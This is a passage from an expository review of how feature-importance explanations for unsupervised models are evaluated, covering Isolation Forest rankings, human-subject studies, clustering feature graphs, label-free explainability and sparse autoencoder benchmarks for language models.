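The first test of DIFFI used some Isolation Forests to rank the features and others to evaluate the ranking. A subset that works well for one detector may not work well for another. Suppose a table contains vibration and four columns of noise. An Isolation Forest makes one cut in five on vibration. If we add an exact copy of vibration, two cuts in six become useful, so the forest may improve even though the copy adds no information. A detector that examines each column separately and reports the most extreme value would not improve. Ranking the copy second may therefore be right if the final detector is an Isolation Forest.

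Carletti and colleagues defend rankings designed for a particular task, and expect that a user with an anomaly detection problem may trust them more than general-purpose ones. This is a good defence if the engineer plans to run an Isolation Forest with fewer sensors. She should test the ranking with the detector she will use. A high score then supports the claim that an Isolation Forest works well with these sensors on data like hers, but doesn't show that another detector would.

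Carletti and colleagues also recommend the forest as a "proxy model" for ranking features because it has few settings to tune. Features selected for use with other detectors should be tested with those detectors, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

A high score also doesn't show that the ranking describes the forest the engineer already has. DIFFI is supposed to explain one trained forest, but the ranking in the experiment combined five. If one of the five relied on an odd feature, a faithful explanation of that forest would have to include it, but the combined ranking might not.

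An evaluation can still be circular even if it uses a different type of detector. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that a measure should not share the assumptions of the explanations it evaluates. Many explanation methods assume that a feature is important if artificial changes to it alter the output. A test that makes the same changes will favour those methods, as happened in the loan experiment.

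### One ranking for every row

Because the feature-selection test evaluates only a global ranking, it can miss even large errors in local explanations. Suppose 100 faults appear only in vibration and another 100 only in flow. A correct method gives all the importance to vibration for the first 100 and to flow for the others. A second method does the reverse, so an engineer who used it would inspect the wrong part after every alert. Both methods give each sensor an average importance of 0.5 over the 200 faults, so they produce the same global scores and the same selection curve.

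Rare faults create a similar problem. If only two of the 200 faults are leaking seals, and only pressure reveals them, pressure belongs near the bottom of the global ranking even though it is the whole explanation for those two faults. Medical data often vary in this way too, and Jiang and colleagues note that the important features can differ between samples in the same dataset.

Researchers can test local explanations directly with synthetic data in which they know why each point is unusual. In *Local Explanation Methods for Isolation Forest*, Bergþórsdóttir (2020) compared four methods this way, and her own variant of DIFFI did better than Local-DIFFI.

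Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a local test similar to the feature-selection test, which needs neither labels nor known feature importance. For each data point, AXE keeps only the n features that the point's explanation ranks highest. It then finds the other points most similar on those features and predicts the model's output for the original point from its outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) stresses that AXE must not use one nearest-neighbour model for all predictions, since the score would then measure the quality of that model instead of the explanations.

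AXE predicts the model's output, not the true label, so it would give a good score to the faithful explanation in the loose temperature sensor example, provided there are enough similar jumps to act as neighbours. In that case, temperature predicts the detector's flags well. AXE would work less well with correlated sensors. If motor current always rises with vibration, either one predicts the flags, so the score wouldn't show which one the detector uses.

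In anomaly detection, if a detector flags 1% of the rows, always predicting "not flagged" is 99% accurate, so a researcher should report the score for flagged rows separately. Even then, AXE would mark even an accurate explanation of a fault unlike any other as wrong, because the fault has only normal rows as neighbours.

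## Do scores obtained without people predict how useful explanations are to people?

A ranking can describe a detector correctly and still not help an engineer find the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate when earlier experiments with people had validated them. Researchers can test a proxy by evaluating the same explanations both with a formula and by how well people do with them. Most of the studies below did this with supervised models, but one from 2009 used an unsupervised task.

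### Topics that people can read

A topic model finds words that tend to occur together in a collection of unlabeled documents. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the model represents each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers often judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model assigns to the words of documents not used in training. They also assumed, usually without measuring it, that the topics meant something to people.

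In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured it with two tasks. In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the other is an intruder, improbable in this topic but probable in another. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people quickly pick apple. If the topic has no common theme, they can only guess. The score is the share of people who find the intruder.

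In topic intrusion, a person reads the title and first sentences of a document and sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share of the document. The score is the average of

log(θ_true / θ_chosen)

where θ_true is the true intruder's share of the document and θ_chosen is the share of the topic the person picked. If everyone finds the intruder, the score is 0. If the intruder makes up 1% of the document and someone picks a topic that makes up 30%, that answer contributes about −3.4.

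Chang and colleagues compared three models on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model (CTM), which can learn that certain topics tend to appear together, had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons and the best score on a second measure of prediction in five. But people did worst with it overall on both tasks. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model that treats the topics as nearly independent, usually did best at word intrusion. When versions of the same model were compared, those with higher likelihood also tended to have topics that people found less coherent. One topic's leading words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

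Held-out likelihood, like a selection score, measures how well a model performs without involving people. The study shows that a model can perform well without producing readable output, even when there are no labels. However, the task may have put CTM at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues suggest that because CTM's topics are correlated, an intruder could come from a closely related topic and seem to belong.

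### Fraud analysts and feature importance

Fraud review is closer to the engineer's work, since analysts also decide what to do about cases that a model flags as suspicious. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw a supervised model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of feature importance, and decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

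The bar charts came from eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in unknown features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several automatic scores for each version. The deletion score measures how quickly the model's confidence falls as features are removed, starting with the most important. The insertion score measures how quickly confidence rises as features are added back in the same order, so it resembles a selection curve without the retraining.

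Here are the results for four of the versions. The last three columns are odds ratios. A clarity of 1.52 means that the odds of a reviewer calling the explanation clear were 52% higher than average. The ratios for confidence and accuracy are relative to reviews that had no explanation.

| How unknown features are filled in | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
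|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| From cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| From each feature's values separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| From values that occur with the known features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Reviewers found the two versions with the best deletion and insertion scores less clear than average, while the clearest version tied for the lowest insertion score. Across all eight versions, the rank correlation between insertion and clarity is about −0.67, though with so few versions this could be chance. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases, allowing for case difficulty and reviewer experience, none of the automatic scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Reviewers were less confident when an explanation concentrated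 on a few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

No version significantly improved accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output). They didn't test whether the automatic scores predicted accuracy, and accuracy varied so little between versions that there was not much to predict. The experiment can't rule out a useful improvement, because the highest odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7.

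### Making explanations less faithful on purpose

The versions of SHAP differed in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference affected the reviewers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanation. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a small peak or valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band, like those that feature-importance methods produce, was meant to show which part of the curve the AI had used. The band covered the peak or valley in the fully correct condition. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley.

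Participants practised on 20 curves, with feedback after each, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the explanation | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 |

Participants were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and the data ruled out a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. This is probably the best evidence here that faithfulness matters to people, because nothing else about the explanations changed. It also suggests that a difference in faithfulness between two fairly good methods, or between two bad ones, may not matter in practice. Even with perfect explanations, many participants stayed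 near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern the AI used.

Baer and colleagues set the correctness of the explanations themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that any automatic score can measure it. A feature-selection score would be a doubtful measure of correctness, because a faithful feature ranking can score poorly.

Automatic scores also do poorly for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income that would have led to a loan. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common automatic measures correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and the correlations varied greatly between datasets. Combining several measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

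### Earlier experiments with images

Several experiments from 2021 made similar comparisons using image classifiers that are now old. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) is the closest in form to the feature-selection test. It used three explanation methods to rank the pixels in photographs of angry and happy faces. Then 62 people and the original classifier had to recognise the emotion from only the top 5% to 60% of pixels, which produced a kind of selection curve for the people and another for the classifier. People consistently did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backprop and worst with those chosen by plain gradients. The classifier's accuracy gave no clear order, and at some percentages it was highest with plain gradients.

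Guided Backprop's explanations barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The method may therefore have succeeded with people because it keeps the outlines that make a face recognisable, whether or not the classifier used them. The human test measured how well people could read the emotion from the remaining pixels, not how well they understood the classifier.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly. Their participants studied images together with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images without any explanation. The usefulness of a method was its participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations. Altogether, 1,150 people took part, and the experiments compared six methods on three problems:

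- A classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by looking at the background. GradCAM was the most useful method, at 1.34, and plain gradients scored only 1.06.
- A classifier distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. Plain gradients tied for the highest score, at 1.13.
- A classifier often confused two kinds of fox. None of the six methods helped significantly.

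The deletion score did not predict which methods were useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Colin and colleagues suggest that the methods failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not what about those parts mattered. Both kinds of fox have ears, so highlighting the ears doesn't show which ear shape mattered. Similarly, a ranking of sensors doesn't show whether a reading was too high or too low.

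Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. They compared users' accuracy with automatic scores that measure how well an explanation's highlighted area matches a box drawn around the object. Across two explanation methods and two sets of images, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. These scores have little to do with feature selection, and an explanation can score well by highlighting the object even if the classifier used the background. Each correlation was calculated across images explained by the same method, so the results don't directly show whether the scores could be used to identify the better method.

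On a varied set of photographs, users were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM and 72.1% with a map that highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier. With three similar training images from the predicted class, they were right 76.1% of the time. But on photographs of dog breeds, accuracy was 57.2% with those training images, compared with 61.7% for users who saw only the classifier's confidence. Among the eleven machine-learning researchers who also took part, those who saw similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, against 68% for those who saw GradCAM maps, but groups of five and six people are too small to support firm conclusions.

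### What slows people down

Another way to validate a proxy is to vary one property of an explanation and see whether the change affects people. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using rules they wrote by hand. The rules supposedly came from a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, which kept anyone from relying on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed observation would affect it. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take extremely long breaks.

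Each new concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds to response time. An extra line added about one second, and an extra item in a rule's output added about two. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. People were also faster when a combination appeared in full in the rules than when they had to look up its name, which Lage and colleagues had not expected. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

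This is the kind of evidence that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted for a proxy. Someone designing similar rules can reasonably use the number of new concepts to estimate roughly how long people will need. A selection score doesn't measure anything like this. It stays the same whether the engineer sees the top three sensors or all 166 features of the musk dataset, though the second list takes longer to read.

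### Is the score at fault, or the human test?

A weak correlation may mean that the automatic score is a bad proxy. It may also mean that the human results are noisy. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variation that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 but the reliabilities are 0.7 for the score and 0.3 for the human results, the observed correlation will be about 0.37. If a study compares a few similar methods, the real differences between them may also be smaller than the noise.

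Noise in the human results can't fully explain why automatic scores fail to match them. In Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, people ranked the methods consistently, but the automatic score gave no clear order. Baer and colleagues showed that people's predictions can reveal large differences in the correctness of explanations. A good measure of faithfulness should therefore predict human results at least when explanations differ that much.

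The human test may also measure the wrong thing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of quality or correctness. Baer and colleagues found that participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings of clarity and confidence are therefore weak evidence against an automatic score.

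Researchers can check a human test by including explanations that are unrelated to the model. Colin and colleagues included a map of visually prominent areas, which lowered accuracy slightly on two of their three problems and hardly changed it on the third. Success at their task therefore seems to depend on information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had people judge whether a label was correct, and a similar map did about as well as GradCAM. Their task may therefore be a poor test of whether an explanation describes the model, though it could still be the right test for someone who only wants to catch the classifier's mistakes.

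The same pattern appears with several tasks and types of explanation, so it seems researchers can't assume that common automatic scores predict usefulness. But the evidence against the feature-selection test itself is indirect, because none of these experiments retrained a model on the top features or involved diagnosing faults flagged by an anomaly detector.

### An experiment with engineers

To validate the feature-selection test, researchers would need to check whether engineers diagnose faults better with higher-scoring rankings. Suppose they simulate 80 weeks of pump data with one fault in each week, such as a worn bearing or a leaking seal. They then know the faulty minutes, which they need to compute the selection scores, and the cause, which they need to mark the engineers' answers. The test can score only global rankings, so each week contains a single fault to ensure that the ranking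 concerns the fault the engineer is looking for.

For each week, the researchers would train a detector and produce seven rankings of the sensors. Four could come from DIFFI, ExIFFI, SHAP and AcME-AD, and the other three from variance, random order and an experienced engineer. In an eighth condition, participants would see no ranking. The researchers would compute each ranking's selection score before any participant saw the ranking.

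If 40 engineers each diagnosed all 80 weeks, with ten weeks in each condition, they would produce 400 diagnoses per condition and 3,200 in total, somewhat fewer than the number of reviews in the fraud study. The researchers would rotate the conditions so that five engineers saw each week in each condition. If 70% of the diagnoses in a condition were correct, the standard error of that percentage (the typical size of its random error) would be about 2.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same engineer aren't independent. Recruiting different people for each condition would take many more engineers. With the variation that Baer and colleagues observed, a one-sided test would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 85% and 100% correctness.

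The analysis should compare rankings within the same week. An obvious fault tends to produce both high selection scores and correct diagnoses, so the two could correlate across weeks even if the ranking made no difference to the engineers. Comparing only the overall averages would also waste data, because with seven rankings a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

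The study should use diagnosis accuracy as its main result and also measure time and confidence, because an explanation may save engineers work without changing their answers, or make them surer of wrong ones. Some of the rankings should be deliberately bad, to varying degrees, so that the study doesn't depend on small differences between good methods.

A few weeks should include a loose temperature sensor or a pair of identical vibration sensors, because a faithful ranking can get a low selection score in those cases. The engineers could then also predict which new minutes the detector will flag. If a high-scoring ranking helped them find the worn bearing while a faithful one helped them predict the detector's false alarms, the selection score would be a valid proxy for diagnosis but not for understanding the detector.

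The researchers should repeat the comparison on another type of machine before recommending the score to other plants. If the score only distinguished the sensible rankings from the random and deliberately bad ones, a plant could use it to reject poor methods but would still need its engineers to choose among the rest.

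## Does the test carry over to clustering, and to features found inside language models?

The feature-selection test needs few changes for clustering, where a clustering algorithm replaces the final anomaly detector. Other models that learn without labels turn each input into a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers first have to decide what importance means for these models. In work on language models, researchers use a related test to evaluate variables that a second network has learned.

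### Clustering patients with a forest

Doctors use clustering to divide patients with one disease into subtypes, and they want to know which genes define each group. Sirocchi, Urschler and Pfeifer (2025), in *Feature graphs for interpretable unsupervised tree ensembles*, rank features for this purpose using an unsupervised random forest. Unlike an Isolation Forest, it looks for good cuts. At each split it draws a few features at random, tries cuts on them, and prefers a cut that produces two compact groups far apart. It judges this by the ratio

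((D_left + D_right) / 2) / D_between

where D_left and D_right are the average squared differences between rows on the same side of the cut, and D_between is the average across the two sides. If four vibration readings are 2, 3, 11 and 12, a cut in the middle has a ratio of 1/81.5, or about 0.01. For the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 the ratio is 0.22, because there is no real gap. Two rows count as similar if they end in the same leaf in many trees, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the rows by similarity.

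To measure importance, Sirocchi and colleagues draw a graph with one node per feature. Whenever a split on one feature leads directly to a split on another, they add weight to the arrow between the two. They tried four weightings and used the share of rows that take the branch for their main comparison. A feature's importance is the total weight of the arrows leaving it, including those that lead to leaves. The two branches of a split together carry every row that reached it, so this total is the share of rows reaching each split on the feature, added up over those splits. If a tree splits 100 rows on vibration, then 60 of them on flow and the other 40 on vibration again, vibration gets 1.4 and flow gets 0.6.

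Counting splits makes sense here because the forest chooses which features to split on. When Sirocchi and colleagues limited it to one random feature per split, as in an Isolation Forest, the graph no longer separated relevant features from irrelevant ones.

Sirocchi and colleagues test the ranking from their selection method, greedy-graph, rather than the importance ranking. Greedy-graph starts with the two features joined by the heaviest connection, then repeatedly adds the feature with the highest average connection to those already chosen. This helps it avoid redundant features. In one set of artificial data, six relevant features formed three pairs, and both members of a pair carried the same information. All six had similar importance, so a ranking by importance could easily have started with both members of one pair. On average, the eight heaviest trios in the graph were exactly the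 eight that take one feature from each pair. Presumably, after a split on one member of a pair, a split on the other separates little more, so the forest seldom uses them in succession. But because the test uses greedy-graph's ranking, a good selection curve is only indirect evidence about the importance scores a doctor would read. Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings can disagree.

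They ran the selection test on ten public datasets. For each k from 2 to at most 12, they trained 30 new forests on the top k features and compared the clusters with the known classes. One of their measures was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how often the clusters and the classes agree about whether a pair of rows belongs together. It averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for a perfect match.

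Greedy-graph mostly did better than two of its three competitors, one of which trains a supervised forest to predict the clusters and reads the importance from that. The third, leave-one-variable-out, removes each feature in turn and measures how compact the clusters are without it. The table gives the mean ARI of the two closest methods:

| Dataset | Features | Greedy-graph | Leave-one-variable-out |
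|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | .820 | .876 |
| Liver disorders | 5 | .033 | .011 |
| Ecoli | 7 | .357 | .369 |
| Breast tissue | 9 | .346 | .352 |
| Glass | 9 | .218 | .148 |
| Wine | 13 | .578 | .506 |
| Lymphography | 18 | .120 | .095 |
| Parkinson | 22 | .209 | .291 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | .125 | .191 |
| Sonar | 60 | .022 | .043 |

Sirocchi and colleagues conclude that greedy-graph outperforms all three. Its ARI was significantly higher than that of leave-one-variable-out on four datasets and significantly lower on the three with the most features. Its normalised mutual information was significantly higher on six datasets and significantly lower on three. These tests treat each dataset separately. If we instead apply the Wilcoxon test to the ten pairs of ARI values in the table, the rank sums are nearly equal, at 26 for greedy-graph and 29 for leave-one-variable-out. Greedy-graph's advantage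 in speed is much clearer. It took 21 seconds on the ionosphere data, compared with 4,347 for leave-one-variable-out.

The comparison included no random feature rankings. The ARI's chance level of 0 can't replace them, because it is the expected score when rows are grouped at random, not when they are clustered using randomly chosen features.

Greedy-graph also had the highest score for monotonicity, which is the share of the curve's total movement that is upward. Sirocchi and colleagues value a curve that keeps rising because users seldom know the best k. But like the stability score based on the curve's slope, this measure can score a bad ranking above a good one. In the invented example with four features, the ranking A, B, C, D scores 0.67, while its reverse scores a perfect 1.

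### Kidney cancer and the alphabet

Clusters can be checked against outside information such as known classes or patient survival. Sirocchi and colleagues took gene activity from 208 patients with kidney cancer and reduced 20,531 genes to 200, which they describe as the 100 with the highest variance and the 100 with the lowest. Greedy-graph selected 15 of these, and clustering on them produced groups of 123, 74 and 11 patients, whose survival differed (p = 0.009). When they started from 500 genes, the p-value was 0.04, and six of the 15 selected genes were the same.

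As with the breast cancer signatures, we need to know how often 15 random genes would do as well, and Sirocchi and colleagues don't report this. Every gene they discuss by name begins with A or Z, such as ABCA13, ACAN, ZNF826 and ZPBP2. Choosing by variance would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but taking both ends of an alphabetical list would. If that is what happened, a nearly arbitrary pool of genes was enough to find groups with different survival. It would also explain why so many of the chosen genes belong to one family, the ABC transporters, which they discuss as a possible biological finding. They do say that medical conclusions would need further analysis.

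A doctor may care more about what distinguishes one group of patients than about the whole clustering. *Federated unsupervised random forest for privacy-preserving patient stratification* trains a forest without labels, then gets importance scores for each cluster by treating membership of that cluster as a label. Sirocchi and colleagues multiply each arrow's weight by the share of its rows that belong to the cluster, so the graphs for all the clusters add up to the overall graph. They checked these graphs on artificial data in which a different feature singled out each cluster, and the right feature had the highest importance every time. The selection test couldn't have provided this check because it covers only global rankings.

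### Importance when the output has no meaning

A clustering produces groups that people can look at, but many unsupervised networks produce only a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the input for later use. In an autoencoder, for example, one part, the encoder, compresses the input into such a list, and another tries to rebuild the input from it. Ordinary importance methods explain a single output, such as the probability of a fault, but it is unclear which number in a representation they should explain.

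Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by turning the list into one number. If f(x) is the representation of the input x, they define

g(z) = f(x) · f(z)

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Here x stays fixed, and z can be any input. Entries that are 0 for x contribute nothing, and large entries count most. The explanation then comes from applying an existing method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, to g at z = x.

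Suppose an encoder turns vibration v and current c into the two numbers 2v and v + c, and both readings are 1. The representation is (2, 2), so g = 2 × 2v + 2 × (v + c) = 6v + 2c. Measured from a reference input of zero, vibration has an importance of 6 and current has 2. These add up to 8, the squared length of the representation, 2² + 2². Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the scores add up in this way, apart from a constant, whenever the underlying method has the matching property for single outputs.

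To test the scores, they replace the most important features of an input with reference values and measure how far its representation moves:

shift = ‖f(x) − f(x with its top features replaced)‖

They tried this on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and an image network trained without labels. Replacing the first few features moved the representation sharply, and later replacements moved it less. The shift was always considerably larger than when they replaced random features. The label-free version of Integrated Gradients gave the largest shifts for all three models.

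Neither the ranking nor the score uses labels, so an engineer could run this test on her own data. It also examines the existing model instead of training a new one. If a loose temperature sensor dominated her encoder, a ranking that faithfully put that sensor first would score well on this test but worse on the feature-selection test. The drawback, as usual with masking, is that the model receives unfamiliar inputs.

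The scores and the test can still give conflicting results. Suppose the encoder produces 3v and c − 1, and both readings are again 1. The representation is (3, 0), so g = 9v and the current gets no importance. But replacing the current with 0 moves the representation to (3, −1). The importance score misses this change because it only measures changes along the direction of the original representation, and this one is perpendicular to it.

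Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared four encoders' importance maps for images of digits. Three of the encoders came from autoencoders trained to copy images, remove noise or fill in missing parts, and the fourth from a classifier trained with labels. The correlations between their maps were only 0.31 to 0.44, so no single list of important pixels would have been faithful to all four.

They then asked whether the individual numbers (units) in a representation become easier to understand if training pushes each to capture a separate property of the image. They trained 120 such networks on each of two image collections. As the pressure towards separation increased, the units' importance maps became slightly less correlated with each other on one collection (a rank correlation of −0.15) but more correlated on the other (0.43). Maps of separate properties can overlap because, for example,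 a shape's size and position are both visible at its edges. Each unit's role was hard to identify even in the networks chosen for their well-separated maps.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models also want internal variables with recognisable meanings. As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers called activations. A concept such as "this text is in French" is usually spread over many of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates the activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger learned dictionary. Researchers often call these entries features, but the other common name, latents, is less confusing because the entries are not input variables.

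Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. For a list of activations x,

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder weights W_E and b_E turn x into the latent values h, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The decoder weights W_D and b_D turn h into x̂, an approximate copy of x. Each latent has its own column in W_D, the direction it adds to the copy when it is active. Training minimises

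‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h|

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises activity in the latents, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose the activations are the pair (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the pair exactly by using the first two latents at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ, or by using only the third at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward using the third latent alone. Researchers hope that the directions that most reduce total latent activity match concepts the language model uses.

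Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so researchers have mostly compared SAEs by two proxies that need no labels. Sparsity is the average number of latents active at once, written L0. Reconstruction is the accuracy of the copy, often measured by how well the language model still predicts the next token when the copy replaces the original activations:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

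H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* its error with the copy, and H₀ its error when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

A useless SAE can have excellent scores on both proxies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reproduce its input perfectly with one active latent at a time, by acting as a lookup table with an entry for every possible list of activations.

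Even an ordinary SAE can become sparser in an unhelpful way, which Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. All pigs are mammals, so a text about a pig should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. The SAE activates fewer latents if the "pig" latent also represents being a mammal and the "mammal" latent comes to mean "mammal, except pigs". Someone who still read the mammal latent as "mammal" would be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

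### Sparse probing

Sparse probing checks whether a few latents capture a concept that people already have labels for. In SAEBench it works as follows:

1. Take texts with a known label, such as biographies of nurses and of people in other professions. Each task has 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.
2. Run the texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent over the tokens of a text.
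3. For each latent, subtract its mean over the texts without the label from its mean over the texts with it. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on those k latents alone.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Karvonen and colleagues repeat this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. They use k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because a concept is easiest for people to interpret when it has its own latent.

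This is feature selection followed by a new model, as in the test for anomaly detectors, but most of the parts have changed roles:

| | Feature-selection test | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Columns of the data | Latents learned by the SAE |
| What picks the top k | The explanation being tested | Labels and a fixed rule |
| What differs between competitors | The ranking | The variables |
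| Final model | New detector or clustering | New logistic regression |
| Number kept | Often a wide range | 1, 2 or 5 |

The feature-selection test compares methods for ranking a fixed set of variables. Sparse probing instead uses one ranking method to compare different sets of variables, so it doesn't test whether an importance ranking is right. It also uses labels before the scoring stage, in steps 3 and 4, although the SAE itself never receives them and measuring accuracy on separate test texts keeps the result from being inflated.

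The fixed rule can affect the result. Like the Laplacian Score, it scores each latent separately, so the top five may be redundant. It also doesn't account for how much a latent varies. Suppose one latent averages 10 on nurses and 8 on everyone else but fluctuates widely, while another is always 1 on nurses and 0 on everyone else. The rule ranks the first higher. Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule because earlier work had found it about as good as more complicated ones.

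### Do better proxies bring better results?

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They compared the SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing. Improvements in sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other measures.

The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. With fewer than 100 active latents, it ranked fifth of the seven types on reconstruction. Yet over most of the usual range of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures, including sparse probing and absorption. The standard ReLU SAE was worst on reconstruction, but a large one with more than 200 active latents had the best result for probing with a single latent.

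Larger dictionaries also generally gave better reconstruction, but absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Choosing a size by reconstruction alone would therefore have favored adding more latents.

Sparse probing distinguished poorly between SAEs, whose scores fell within a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier team that found its own probing measure noisy even with 61 datasets. A latent can also score high accuracy despite absorption. For example, if a latent for words starting with S misses 5% of them but never activates on other words, it is still 97.5% accurate on a test set where half the words start with S.

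Some tasks are also so easy that scores barely differ. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of sparse probing, every score on one task is at least 0.991, while scores on another range from 0.551 to 0.856.

Two of the other measures remove latents instead of keeping them. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier has learned to recognise professions partly by gender. The researchers set the latents most related to gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation applies a similar test to several classes. Removing the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class without affecting the others. As with sensors, removing latents tests whether they are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. The results again depend on the number removed. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing from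 5 to 500 latents and focused on 20, which a person could inspect by hand.

Matryoshka and similar designs led by 30–40% on correlation removal and absorption, a much clearer difference than probing produced. But the lead on correlation removal didn't appear in Pythia-160M, the smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia-160M represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. If so, a low score may reflect the language model rather than the SAE, much as a poor detector lowers AUC_FS.

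Another measure, automated interpretability, replaces human readers with a language model. The model describes a latent after seeing texts that activate it, then in a separate call uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts will activate it. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that such judgements correlate with people's. Ten of the 14 texts are random, however, so if the latent is inactive in all ten, a judge could reach 71% accuracy by always predicting "inactive".

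Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. They suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a reasonable compromise, but no single setting was best on every measure.

### Weak and strong baselines

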